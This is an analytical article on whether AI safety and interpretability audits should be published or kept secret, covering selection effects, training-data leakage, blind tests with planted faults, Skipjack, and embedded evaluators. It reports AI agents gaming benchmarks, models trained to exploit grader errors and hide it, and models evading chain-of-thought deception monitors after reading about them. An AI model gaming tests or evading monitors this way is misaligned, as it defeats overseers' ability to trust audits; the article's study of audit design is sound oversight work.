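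To test how much luck could affect rankings, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap is unsurprising, but a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but this experiment did not rely on their judgment of competitors.

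Outsiders who see one published score cannot tell how many variants the company tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden attempts it would take before a published lead was no longer good evidence of a real advantage. That number depends on how similar the variants' scores tend to be, because near-copies give a company fewer chances of a lucky result. In their illustrative scenarios, 27 related variants are equivalent to 5 to 19 independent ones.

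Selection can undermine a secret audit in the same way. Consider again an audit that misses 10% of faulty models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, when 10% of models are faulty. Suppose a developer discards any model that fails and makes a new one by an unrelated method. About 1.2% of the models that pass are then faulty, as before, so selection does no harm in this case.

The result is very different if the candidates share a fault. Suppose that the developer has 20 variants of one model, that either all of them are faulty or none is, and that the audit errs independently on each. If all are faulty, the chance that at least one passes is

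1 − (1 − 0.1)²⁰ ≈ 0.88

If all are sound, at least one is almost certain to pass. The chance that a released model is faulty is then

(0.1 × 0.88) / (0.1 × 0.88 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 8.9%

This is hardly better than the 10% before the audit. Real variants will usually fall between these extremes, because an audit that misses a fault in one variant is likely to miss it in a similar one. If an audit that missed the fault in one variant always missed it in the others, the extra attempts would add nothing and the figure would return to 1.2%.

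Even if evaluators report only "pass" or "fail", a developer can still select model versions that pass, because it needs no other information to do so. To address this, evaluators would have to limit the number of attempts or publish that number. Publishing it would reveal nothing about how the audit works.

AI systems that carry out research may exploit tests in both of these ways. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on AI agents it had assigned to reduce alignment failures in small models. The agents could optimise for some benchmarks, while Anthropic held out others. Anthropic detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a luckier score, and others built training data that imitated the benchmark.

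### Descriptions of tests in training data

Publishing a test can weaken it when its description ends up in models' training data. To guard against this, Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models whose initial training had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail evaluation.

In 2026, researchers at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen tested whether such descriptions affect models' safety scores. They further trained three open models on about 106 million tokens of documents describing seven typical features of safety evaluations, such as ethical dilemmas and placeholder text. The documents contained no test questions and did not describe how a model should behave. Two of the models then scored consistently safer. The table gives the results for one of them, Nemotron 49B.

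| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on a benchmark of harmful tasks | 9.9% | 31.0% |
| Harmful actions in the agentic misalignment evaluation | 56.3% | 3.2% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 4.5% | 12.3% |

The third model had mixed results and lost some of its general ability. Models trained on control documents did not improve as much. Answers that never mentioned a test also scored as safer, so a developer could not remove the effect by discarding answers that mentioned one.

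The models may have learned to recognise tests and behave better in them, or they may have become more cautious everywhere. The rise in refusals of harmless requests is consistent with general caution, but could also occur if those requests looked like a test. The researchers did not compare the models in conditions resembling ordinary use, which might have helped distinguish these explanations. Their experiment shows that descriptions of evaluations can change the scores, but it does not show that the new scores are misleading.

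More direct evidence comes from researchers at the University of Canterbury and Google DeepMind, who trained eight open models on documents about a monitor that searches a model's chain of thought for deception. These models escaped detection more often than models without the information. On one task, undetected deception by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rose from 1.7% to 25.7%. On a harder task, the monitor's detection rate fell by 7.4 percentage points.

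The largest figures probably overstate the danger from an ordinary publication. For those results, the documents included advice on avoiding the monitor, and the researchers chose the versions of each model with the most undetected deception. The effect collapsed when they diluted the documents with other text, and real training data contains such material in much lower concentrations.

Neither experiment tested an interpretability audit. A model that has read about a chain-of-thought monitor can write different reasoning, and the models that were better at changing their reasoning when instructed to also escaped detection more often. A model would have to change its activations to defeat a probe, and these experiments do not show whether reading about the probe would enable it to do that.

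### Who has to be kept from the method

Secrecy from the public is most useful against descriptions in training data. It does little about a developer's use of its own audit.

| How a test loses value | Does secrecy from the public prevent it? | What the developer must also do |
|---|---|---|
| Training against it | Only by other developers | Keep the method and its detailed results from its training teams |
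| Selecting among models | Only by other developers | Limit or report the number of candidates |
| Descriptions in training data | Mostly, unless the method leaks | Keep internal documents about it out of training |

A developer could still take every precaution in the last column after publishing its method, although it would also have to filter out other people's descriptions of it. It could not stop other developers from training against the method. Such training would harm anyone who relied on those developers' clean audits.

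### The comparison with a held-out test set

Machine learning researchers already use a form of secrecy when they set aside part of their data before training and use it only to test the finished model. A model might have memorised the answers to its training examples, so its accuracy on examples left out of training is a better estimate of how it will perform on new ones. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares such testing to an exam that means nothing if the student has seen the questions, and describes a Google pilot that hides test prompts from the company.

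In an exam or an ordinary held-out test, however, only the questions are secret. Anyone can know that the score is the percentage of correct answers, and can object if that is a poor measure. Withholding the design of an interpretability audit also hides the scoring method. Outsiders then cannot tell whether the method measures deception or, like guided backpropagation, gives a convincing result for another reason.

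Unlike an examiner, who knows the right answers, an auditor also does not know whether the model has a hidden goal. The auditor can estimate the audit's error rate only from other models, such as those with planted faults. A compromised audit is also harder to replace than a leaked test. Researchers can often collect more test questions from the same source and score them as before, but a new interpretability method needs its own validation.

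Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators may need to hide their methods and metrics as well as their test data. In their example, an evaluator measures only a classifier's true positive rate, the share of real cases it catches. A developer who knew this could raise the rate at the expense of other measures. In the extreme case, a classifier that flagged everything would score 100%. But this is a flaw in the metric, and if the metric were published, any statistician could recommend measuring false alarms too.

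Bucknall and colleagues' comparison with Volkswagen's emissions scandal is harder to answer. Software in the company's cars used steering, speed, engine running time and air pressure to recognise the official test, and made the emission controls work less well at other times. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that Volkswagen could not have done this so precisely without detailed knowledge of the test. Regulators could still have published how they measured emissions and made cheating harder by varying the driving conditions unpredictably. Keeping the conditions secret offers less protection in AI testing, because developers usually know when a test is taking place and control the system being tested.

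Bucknall and colleagues consider it a compelling counterargument that outsiders need to see evaluations to judge their quality. They respond that secrecy can be a matter of degree and that an accreditation body could check evaluators.

### One benchmark with both problems

SWE-bench Verified, a public test of programming ability, suffered from both leaked answers and faulty scoring. It contains 500 real problems from open-source software, and a model must fix each one without seeing the tests that the fix must pass. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 after three experts reviewed each problem, and stopped reporting scores on it about 18 months later.

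OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new review of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests rejected correct programs, for instance because they required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Even if the other 362 problems are sound, about 16% of the full benchmark is flawed.

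The answers were also on the internet. OpenAI found that models from three companies could reproduce the original fixes or exact details of the problem descriptions for some tasks. A model that had memorized a fix could pass a faulty test that a good programmer would fail. Because faulty tests lowered some scores and leaked answers raised others, nobody could correct the total without knowing the size of both effects.

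Secrecy might have prevented the leak, but the tests would still have been flawed. The first expert review missed the flaws, and OpenAI found them later in its own benchmark, so neither private checking nor publication caught them quickly. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later reported that the best pass rate on the public portion of SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The increase alone is not enough to tell how much came from better programming and how much from exposure to the answers.

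Publishing an interpretability audit could likewise change the error rate its developer measured. If the miss rate in the earlier example rose from 10% to 30%, about 3.6% of the models that passed would be faulty instead of 1.2%, and readers who trusted the published rate would be too confident. If the developer withheld the audit, the miss rate might stay at 10%, but outsiders could not verify that figure.

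A test's error rate can change even if the test stays secret. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* describes lie detectors that researchers deliberately use in training. When the new training data differs from the data used to build a detector, the detector can flag too many honest answers for people to review. A developer with a secret audit would also have to remeasure the audit's errors as its models changed. If the method were published, outsiders could repeat the measurement on newer models with planted faults and find out whether publication had weakened the method.

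## Checking a method without publishing it

A developer that withholds an audit method can still have it checked privately. It can run blind tests, in which auditors look for a planted fault without knowing what it is, or let outside experts inspect the method in confidence. A blind test measures errors only on faults the testers thought to plant. The value of a confidential review depends on what the experts may examine, how long they have and what they may publish.

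### Four teams and one planted fault

Anthropic ran a blind test in 2025 on the model that added chocolate to its recipes. One group of researchers planted the fault behind a strict information barrier, and four teams that knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. The first group did the following:

1. They invented 52 errors that an automated grader might make.
2. They trained Claude Haiku 3.5 on model-written documents that described the errors as real.
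3. They trained it to exploit 47 of the errors.
4. In parallel, they trained it never to admit why it behaved this way, partly by teaching it that graders penalise such admissions.
5. They tested whether it would also exploit errors that it had not practised exploiting, including the remaining five.

The model exploited errors it had not practised. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that a grader supposedly rewards them, so the researchers could be fairly sure that the model was pursuing a high score and had not just learned 47 separate habits.

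Three of the teams received the model and a representative sample of its training data, while the fourth had no access to the data. After an open investigation, the organisers showed the teams one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to identify its root cause and list other bad behaviours with the same cause. A correct answer had to mention the grader's errors and list all 52 behaviours.

When the teams asked the model to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When they wrote the beginning of a supposedly private note for it to finish, it sometimes revealed that it was taking care not to mention graders. Some teams also searched the features of a sparse autoencoder. The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, and the fourth team failed without it. Each successful audit depended on finding the few training documents that described the grader's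 errors, because the team could then read the list of errors or ask the model for it.

If data access had made no difference, there would still have been a one in four chance that the one team to fail was the team without data. The result alone is therefore weak evidence that data access mattered. How the other three teams found the answer is stronger evidence, though Anthropic warns that a real model's faults may not trace back to a small set of documents.

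The exercise tested diagnosis more than detection, because the teams knew that something was wrong with the model. It also could not measure false alarms, because no team examined a sound model for comparison. All four teams examined the same fault, so the results don't show how often an audit misses other faults. Adding more teams would have shown more about how auditors differ, but would not have fixed this.

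### How far ten successes go

To estimate a miss rate, testers need many different faults. If an audit misses a share *m* of faults and the faults are independent, the chance that it catches all *n* of them is

(1 − *m*)ⁿ

Testers can rule out a miss rate with 95% confidence if it would produce such a perfect result less than 5% of the time. For ten faults, the highest miss rate that they cannot rule out is

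*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

An audit that catches ten planted faults out of ten may still miss as many as 26% of similar faults. At that miss rate, about 3.1% of the models that pass would be faulty in the earlier example, where 10% of models are faulty and the audit wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If the audit catches only nine of the ten, the upper limit on its miss rate rises to 39%. The audit would have to catch 59 planted faults out of 59 to bring that limit below 5%, and 299 out of 299 to bring it below 1%.

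These figures hold only if the faults differ from one another. If testers planted all ten with the same recipe and changed only the details, an audit that caught one would probably catch the rest, so ten successes would be little stronger evidence than one.

Outsiders could test a secret audit method without seeing it. An independent body could plant faults in some models, mix them with sound ones, send the developer the whole set under code numbers, and publish how many faults the audit missed and how many sound models it flagged. This would be hard for some methods. A natural language autoencoder, for example, starts as two copies of the model under study, so the developer might have to train a new one for every test model. The independent body would also need models like the developer's own, which it could probably get only from the developer.

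### Why planted faults may not resemble real ones

Planting more faults of the same kind makes the measured miss rate more precise, but the rate will still be wrong if real faults are of a different kind. Suppose an audit misses 5% of faults of the planted kind, but half of all real faults are of another kind, which it always misses. The true miss rate is then 52.5%, and about 6.1% of the models that pass are faulty, rather than the 0.6% calculated from the measured rate.

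In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that tests of deception face a serious problem because researchers lack examples they can confidently label as either strategic deception or honesty. They use "strategic deception" to mean a model trying to create a false belief in order to achieve something.

Checking a deception detector is difficult partly because behaviour can mislead people without any plan behind it. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice. Smith and colleagues think this model resembles the opossum, since it is probably responding to the name in a fixed way and not trying to make Alice believe anything. A detector that catches this model might miss one that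 lies strategically, or vice versa.

Models may also treat a test as fiction. In one prompt from MASK, a public benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but narrated its own posture and facial expression, as a novelist would. MASK would count the answer as dishonest, even if Gemini was only playing a role and not trying to deceive anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

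A prompt can change what a model takes to be true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They concluded that Gemini was better described as mistaken about its identity than as lying about it.

Smith and colleagues had hoped that training a fault into a model, as Anthropic did, would avoid these ambiguities, but they came to doubt it. Ordinary training changes what a model does but may not change its beliefs. Training on documents about a false fact doesn't always implant the belief, especially if the fact is implausible. And once researchers have trained a model to conceal a belief, they can't confirm that it holds the belief by asking it. Anthropic's test partly answers this last objection, because it checked whether the model made errors it hadn't been trained to make, rather than relying on what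 the model said. Smith and colleagues think beliefs that affect behaviour in this way are promising to study, but they note that the model might still be playing a role.

An interpretability audit also requires planted and real deception to share something inside the model. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is just a table of stored answers, some of them lies. No pattern in the storage would separate the lies from the rest, so a probe trained on some of the lies could not find the others. Real language models are not tables, but the example shows that the existence of a common internal sign of deception is an assumption that needs testing. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently demonstrate that detectors work on real deception, though they do not predict that detectors will fail.

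Their argument is weaker for simpler faults, such as a habit of exploiting a grader's errors, because a planted fault of this kind may closely resemble a real one. Researchers also reported in 2026 that auditing techniques can be made to produce confident wrong answers.

Smith and colleagues could make these criticisms because they could read the benchmark's prompts and run them on several models. If a developer publishes only that it caught 57 of 60 planted faults, outsiders can't judge whether those faults were more like the opossum or the poker player. A general description of each fault would let them consider that question, even without access to the test models.

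### Five cryptographers and a classified cipher

Experts given confidential access can examine an unpublished method on the public's behalf. The US government tried this with Skipjack, the NSA's classified cipher. In April 1993 it proposed to put Skipjack on Clipper, a chip for encrypting telephone calls. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key so that investigators with legal authority could listen in. To reassure the public, the President offered outside experts access to the cipher and the right to report their findings. NIST invited eleven experts, and five accepted.

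Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993), in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, found no significant risk that anyone could break the then-secret cipher Skipjack by a shortcut. Its key had 80 bits, 24 more than the key of DES. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would be 24 × 1.5 = 36 years before trying every Skipjack key cost as much as trying every DES key did in 1993. They also concluded that Skipjack would remain strong even if its design became public.

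Brickell and colleagues reached these conclusions in little more than five weeks. Their panel met for three days in June and three in July, worked individually in between, and reported on 28 July. Skipjack's designer explained the reason for every feature, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team described how dozens of people had tried to break it. The panel also ran statistical tests on an NSA supercomputer, with help from NSA programmers, and checked the cipher against differential cryptanalysis. But an evaluation as large as the NSA's own, or the public work on DES, would have taken "many man-years", so the panel mainly reviewed the agency's process, and its verdict rested partly on the NSA's account of its own tests.

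All five members were highly qualified. Walter Tuchman, for example, had led the final design of DES. But not all of them were independent of the project, since David Maher of AT&T was working on a telephone security device that used the chip.

### What the panel left out

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the system around the cipher. The NSA had given Blaze sample cards containing a related chip and agreed that he could publish the results. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) explains how the flaw worked.

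A chip refused to decrypt a message until it had received a 128-bit field that allowed the government to recover the key. The field contained a 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit key for that conversation in encrypted form, and a 16-bit checksum. The receiving chip could not check the serial number or the encrypted key, because it did not know the sender's own key. It could check only the checksum. A random field therefore had one chance in

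2^16 = 65,536

of passing. A user could try random fields on their own card until it accepted one, and then send that field with the message. The receiving chip would decrypt the message as usual, but investigators who intercepted it would recover nothing useful.

NIST correctly replied in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that the flaw did not weaken anyone's privacy. It quoted Blaze's draft as saying that the search took 28 minutes, too long for setting up a telephone call. It also stated that government researchers had already known, and accepted, that a determined user could defeat the escrow feature. If so, the public learned of the weakness only because someone outside the government found it too.

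The panel's interim report covered only the cipher and deferred the wider system to a final report, so the panel had not made a mistake. But a reader could easily have taken its finding of "no significant risk" as a verdict on Clipper as a whole. Similarly, an expert who confirms that a probe's code is correct may leave open whether the probe detects deception, or whether anyone acts on its alarms.

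The panel had also accepted that Skipjack should stay classified, partly because publication would let people build devices that used the cipher without the escrow feature. Blaze found a way to bypass the escrow feature without learning how Skipjack worked. He needed only a working device, a way to send it inputs, and permission to publish. Outsiders who could submit their own models to a secret audit might find some of its faults in the same way.

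### Skipjack after declassification

The NSA published the Skipjack cipher on 24 June 1998. Eli Biham, Adi Shamir and colleagues wrote up their first observations the next day, after several hours of work (*Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR*, 1998). Two days later, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues had a stronger result. After removing three of Skipjack's 320 XOR operations, they could find the key in seconds on a personal computer (*Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts*, 1998). They concluded that Skipjack did not have "a conservative design with a large margin of safety".

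Their best-known attack, described by Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005) in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, worked on the cipher with one of its 32 rounds removed. It relied on combinations of differences between two messages that can never occur. Skipjack divides its 64 bits into four words. Suppose two messages differ only in the second word before round 5. Their fourth words must then be identical after round 16. But if the messages differ only in the first word after round 28, working backwards shows that their fourth words must have differed after round 16. Any trial key that implies both conditions is therefore wrong, and the attacker discards such keys until few remain.

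The attack on 31 rounds needed at least 2^34 (about 17 billion) chosen messages and 2^78 steps. Trying every key would take 2^80 steps, so the attack was only about four times faster, and it also required more than two million terabytes of memory. Biham and colleagues could not extend it directly to the full cipher.

These results support the panel's claim that Skipjack's strength did not depend on secrecy, since publication did not make the cipher easy to break. But the panel did not tell users how small a change to the design would have let an attack work. Someone choosing a cipher for the next 30 years would want to know that, because attacks tend to improve. An audit report has the same limitation if it records a pass but omits how close the model came to failing.

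Besides access, the 1998 researchers had five more years of published cryptanalysis to draw on, and nobody had given them a deadline. Publication also let others correct the critics. A second group announced attacks on up to 28 rounds, and in 2001 Louis Granboulan showed that some of them did not work as described. A confidential panel might never have learned of such a mistake.

### Assessors inside AI companies

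AI developers have begun giving outside experts longer and broader access than the Skipjack panel had. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The company therefore lets evaluators see unpublished information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

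According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have offices at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing what they cover. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic may share architecture details case by case, and that the six are kept separate even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Withholding the architecture could matter for interpretability audits, which read activations from particular layers.

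METR had worked under stricter terms before. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it made no redactions. They based the review solely on the company's internal report, so they judged Anthropic's argument more than its methods.

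In METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators had more access and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether their findings depended on the redacted material. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Confidential access did not prevent METR from publishing a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic. In an earlier review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and publicly assessed the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them.

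OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November 2026. Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

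Critics consider this much less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Von Arx says such conversations help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. Apollo's position resembles the Skipjack panel's, since no one may be responsible for finding a fault outside the agreed claims.

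### May the assessors test the audits?

An assessor who tests only the models would give a second opinion on them but would not measure the error rate of the developer's own audit. The agreements differ on whether assessors test only the models.

| Assessor | What it examines | Models or methods? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Both, if "practices" includes audits |
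| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Both |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Models |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, then possibly the monitors | Models first, methods later |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of alignment evaluations | Methods |

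Transluce has the clearest mandate to check methods. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes its task as finding gaps and possible improvements in OpenAI's alignment evaluations. But its first engagement lasts only six weeks, and it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The evaluations it examines also don't have to include interpretability audits. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, but it will apply its own tools to OpenAI's models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

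METR's first assessment at OpenAI could reveal something that planted faults cannot. It will look for misbehaviour that the company's existing tests and monitors may have missed, and any misbehaviour it finds will have arisen without anyone planting it. Suppose that METR independently finds 20 kinds of misbehaviour and OpenAI's tests had caught 15 of them. The tests missed

5 / 20 = 25%

of what METR found. The true miss rate would probably be higher, because both searches are likely to find the obvious cases and overlook the subtle ones. Even so, such a figure would partly avoid the objections of Smith and colleagues, and METR could publish it without describing OpenAI's tests.

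The companies choose their own assessors, and better access does not remove that weakness. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open during the talks. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no equity in the company. An embedded assessor, like a defence expert under a protective order, may know of a fault and be unable to describe it. Unlike such an expert, METR and Apollo can at least tell readers that a redaction affects their conclusions.

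### Results that outsiders cannot reproduce

Replication can be impossible even when nobody is deliberately keeping a test secret. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It concludes that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Simula's researchers based this conclusion on what outsiders would need to reproduce the results, which they judged from the documents without testing the models.

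Some results depend on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks, some on proprietary evaluation methods, some on large computing budgets, and some on configurations that the public interface does not offer. Publishing a method would remove only some of these obstacles to reproducing them. A university with the full design of an interpretability audit still could not run it on Claude without access to the model's activations, though it could try the method on open models, as outsiders did with natural language autoencoders.

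Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and credits Anthropic with disclosing more than either about comparisons with other models and about test material in training data. It also describes a problem with how developers present outside findings. The UK AI Safety Institute had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included this finding in the card, but quietly and beneath a reassuring headline, according to Simula. An independent result may have less effect on readers if the developer writes the summary.

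### Partial and delayed disclosure

Developers can also disclose part of a method, or disclose all of it later. The table shows how far four such options restore the ordinary scientific checks.

| Option | Peer review | Replication | Control tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish error rates, withhold the method | Of the statistics only | No | Only if the developer runs them |
| Publish the method, withhold the test cases | Yes | Yes, with new cases | Yes |
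| Commit to the method cryptographically | Not until the developer reveals it | Not until then | Not until then |
| Publish after a fixed delay | Yes, late | Yes, late | Yes, late |

A developer can publish an audit's error rates without helping anyone design a model that passes. It should give counts rather than percentages, because a reader who sees "ten out of ten" instead of "100%" can calculate that the audit might still miss up to 26% of such faults (at 95% confidence). Readers would also need the number of false alarms, the version of the audit, and a description of the planted faults. That description carries a risk, since a list of the faults the audit misses would help anyone trying to evade it.

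An error rate does not show why a method succeeds or whether a simpler one would do as well, as a simple text search did in Anthropic's 2025 exercise. The developer could run controls, such as trying a simpler method on the same faults, and publish the results. Outsiders would still have to trust that the controls were suitable, unless a confidential assessor confirmed this.

A developer can release the method but withhold the test cases. This option restores the most outside scrutiny, because outsiders can build their own planted faults and controls. Researchers exposed the interpretability illusions this way. Outsiders could not check the developer's original error rate, which might reflect unusually easy faults, but they could measure a new one. Withholding the cases prevents models from memorising them, but other developers can still train against the method.

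**A cryptographic commitment.** A developer can fix its method in advance without revealing it. It puts the audit's code, instructions and pass mark into a file *M*, adds a long random number *r*, and publishes

*c* = *H*(*r*, *M*)

where *H* is a hash function, which is hard to reverse. The random number prevents people from guessing the file and checking their guess. The developer cannot feasibly find a different file that gives the same *c*, so when it later reveals *r* and *M*, anyone can confirm that it has not changed them.

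A commitment does not restore any of the three checks by itself, but it prevents a developer from quietly changing the audit after seeing the result. It would also reveal a change of version. If New York's commission had recorded a hash of the DNA program it approved, comparing it with a hash of the program in use from mid-2011 would have shown that the two programs differed, but not how they differed or whether the difference mattered.

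The scheme has gaps. A developer could commit to 20 methods and reveal only the one that its model passed, so it would have to number its commitments publicly and eventually reveal every method. A witness, such as an embedded assessor, would have to confirm that the developer ran the committed code on the model it released. Committing to a method also doesn't make the method valid. Guided backpropagation would have produced the same misleading pictures even if its inventors had first published a hash of it.

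Delaying publication keeps a method out of the training data of models that finish training before it is published. Publication then makes every check possible, but the developer needs a new method for later models, or evidence that the old one still works on them. If each new method needs 59 planted faults to establish a miss rate below 5%, frequent replacement will take a lot of work.

Outside testing adds to the wait. Readers of the Claude Opus 4.6 system card waited five to six months for independent evidence about natural language autoencoders. A developer could reduce the harm of such a wait by publishing error rates and a commitment at the time of the audit, and by re-examining models still in use if outsiders later found a fault in the method.

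How long publication is delayed should depend on how long people will rely on the result. The NSA waited five years to publish Skipjack, and by then, according to Blaze, the government had abandoned Clipper. Open analysis came too late to help anyone decide whether to buy a Clipper telephone.
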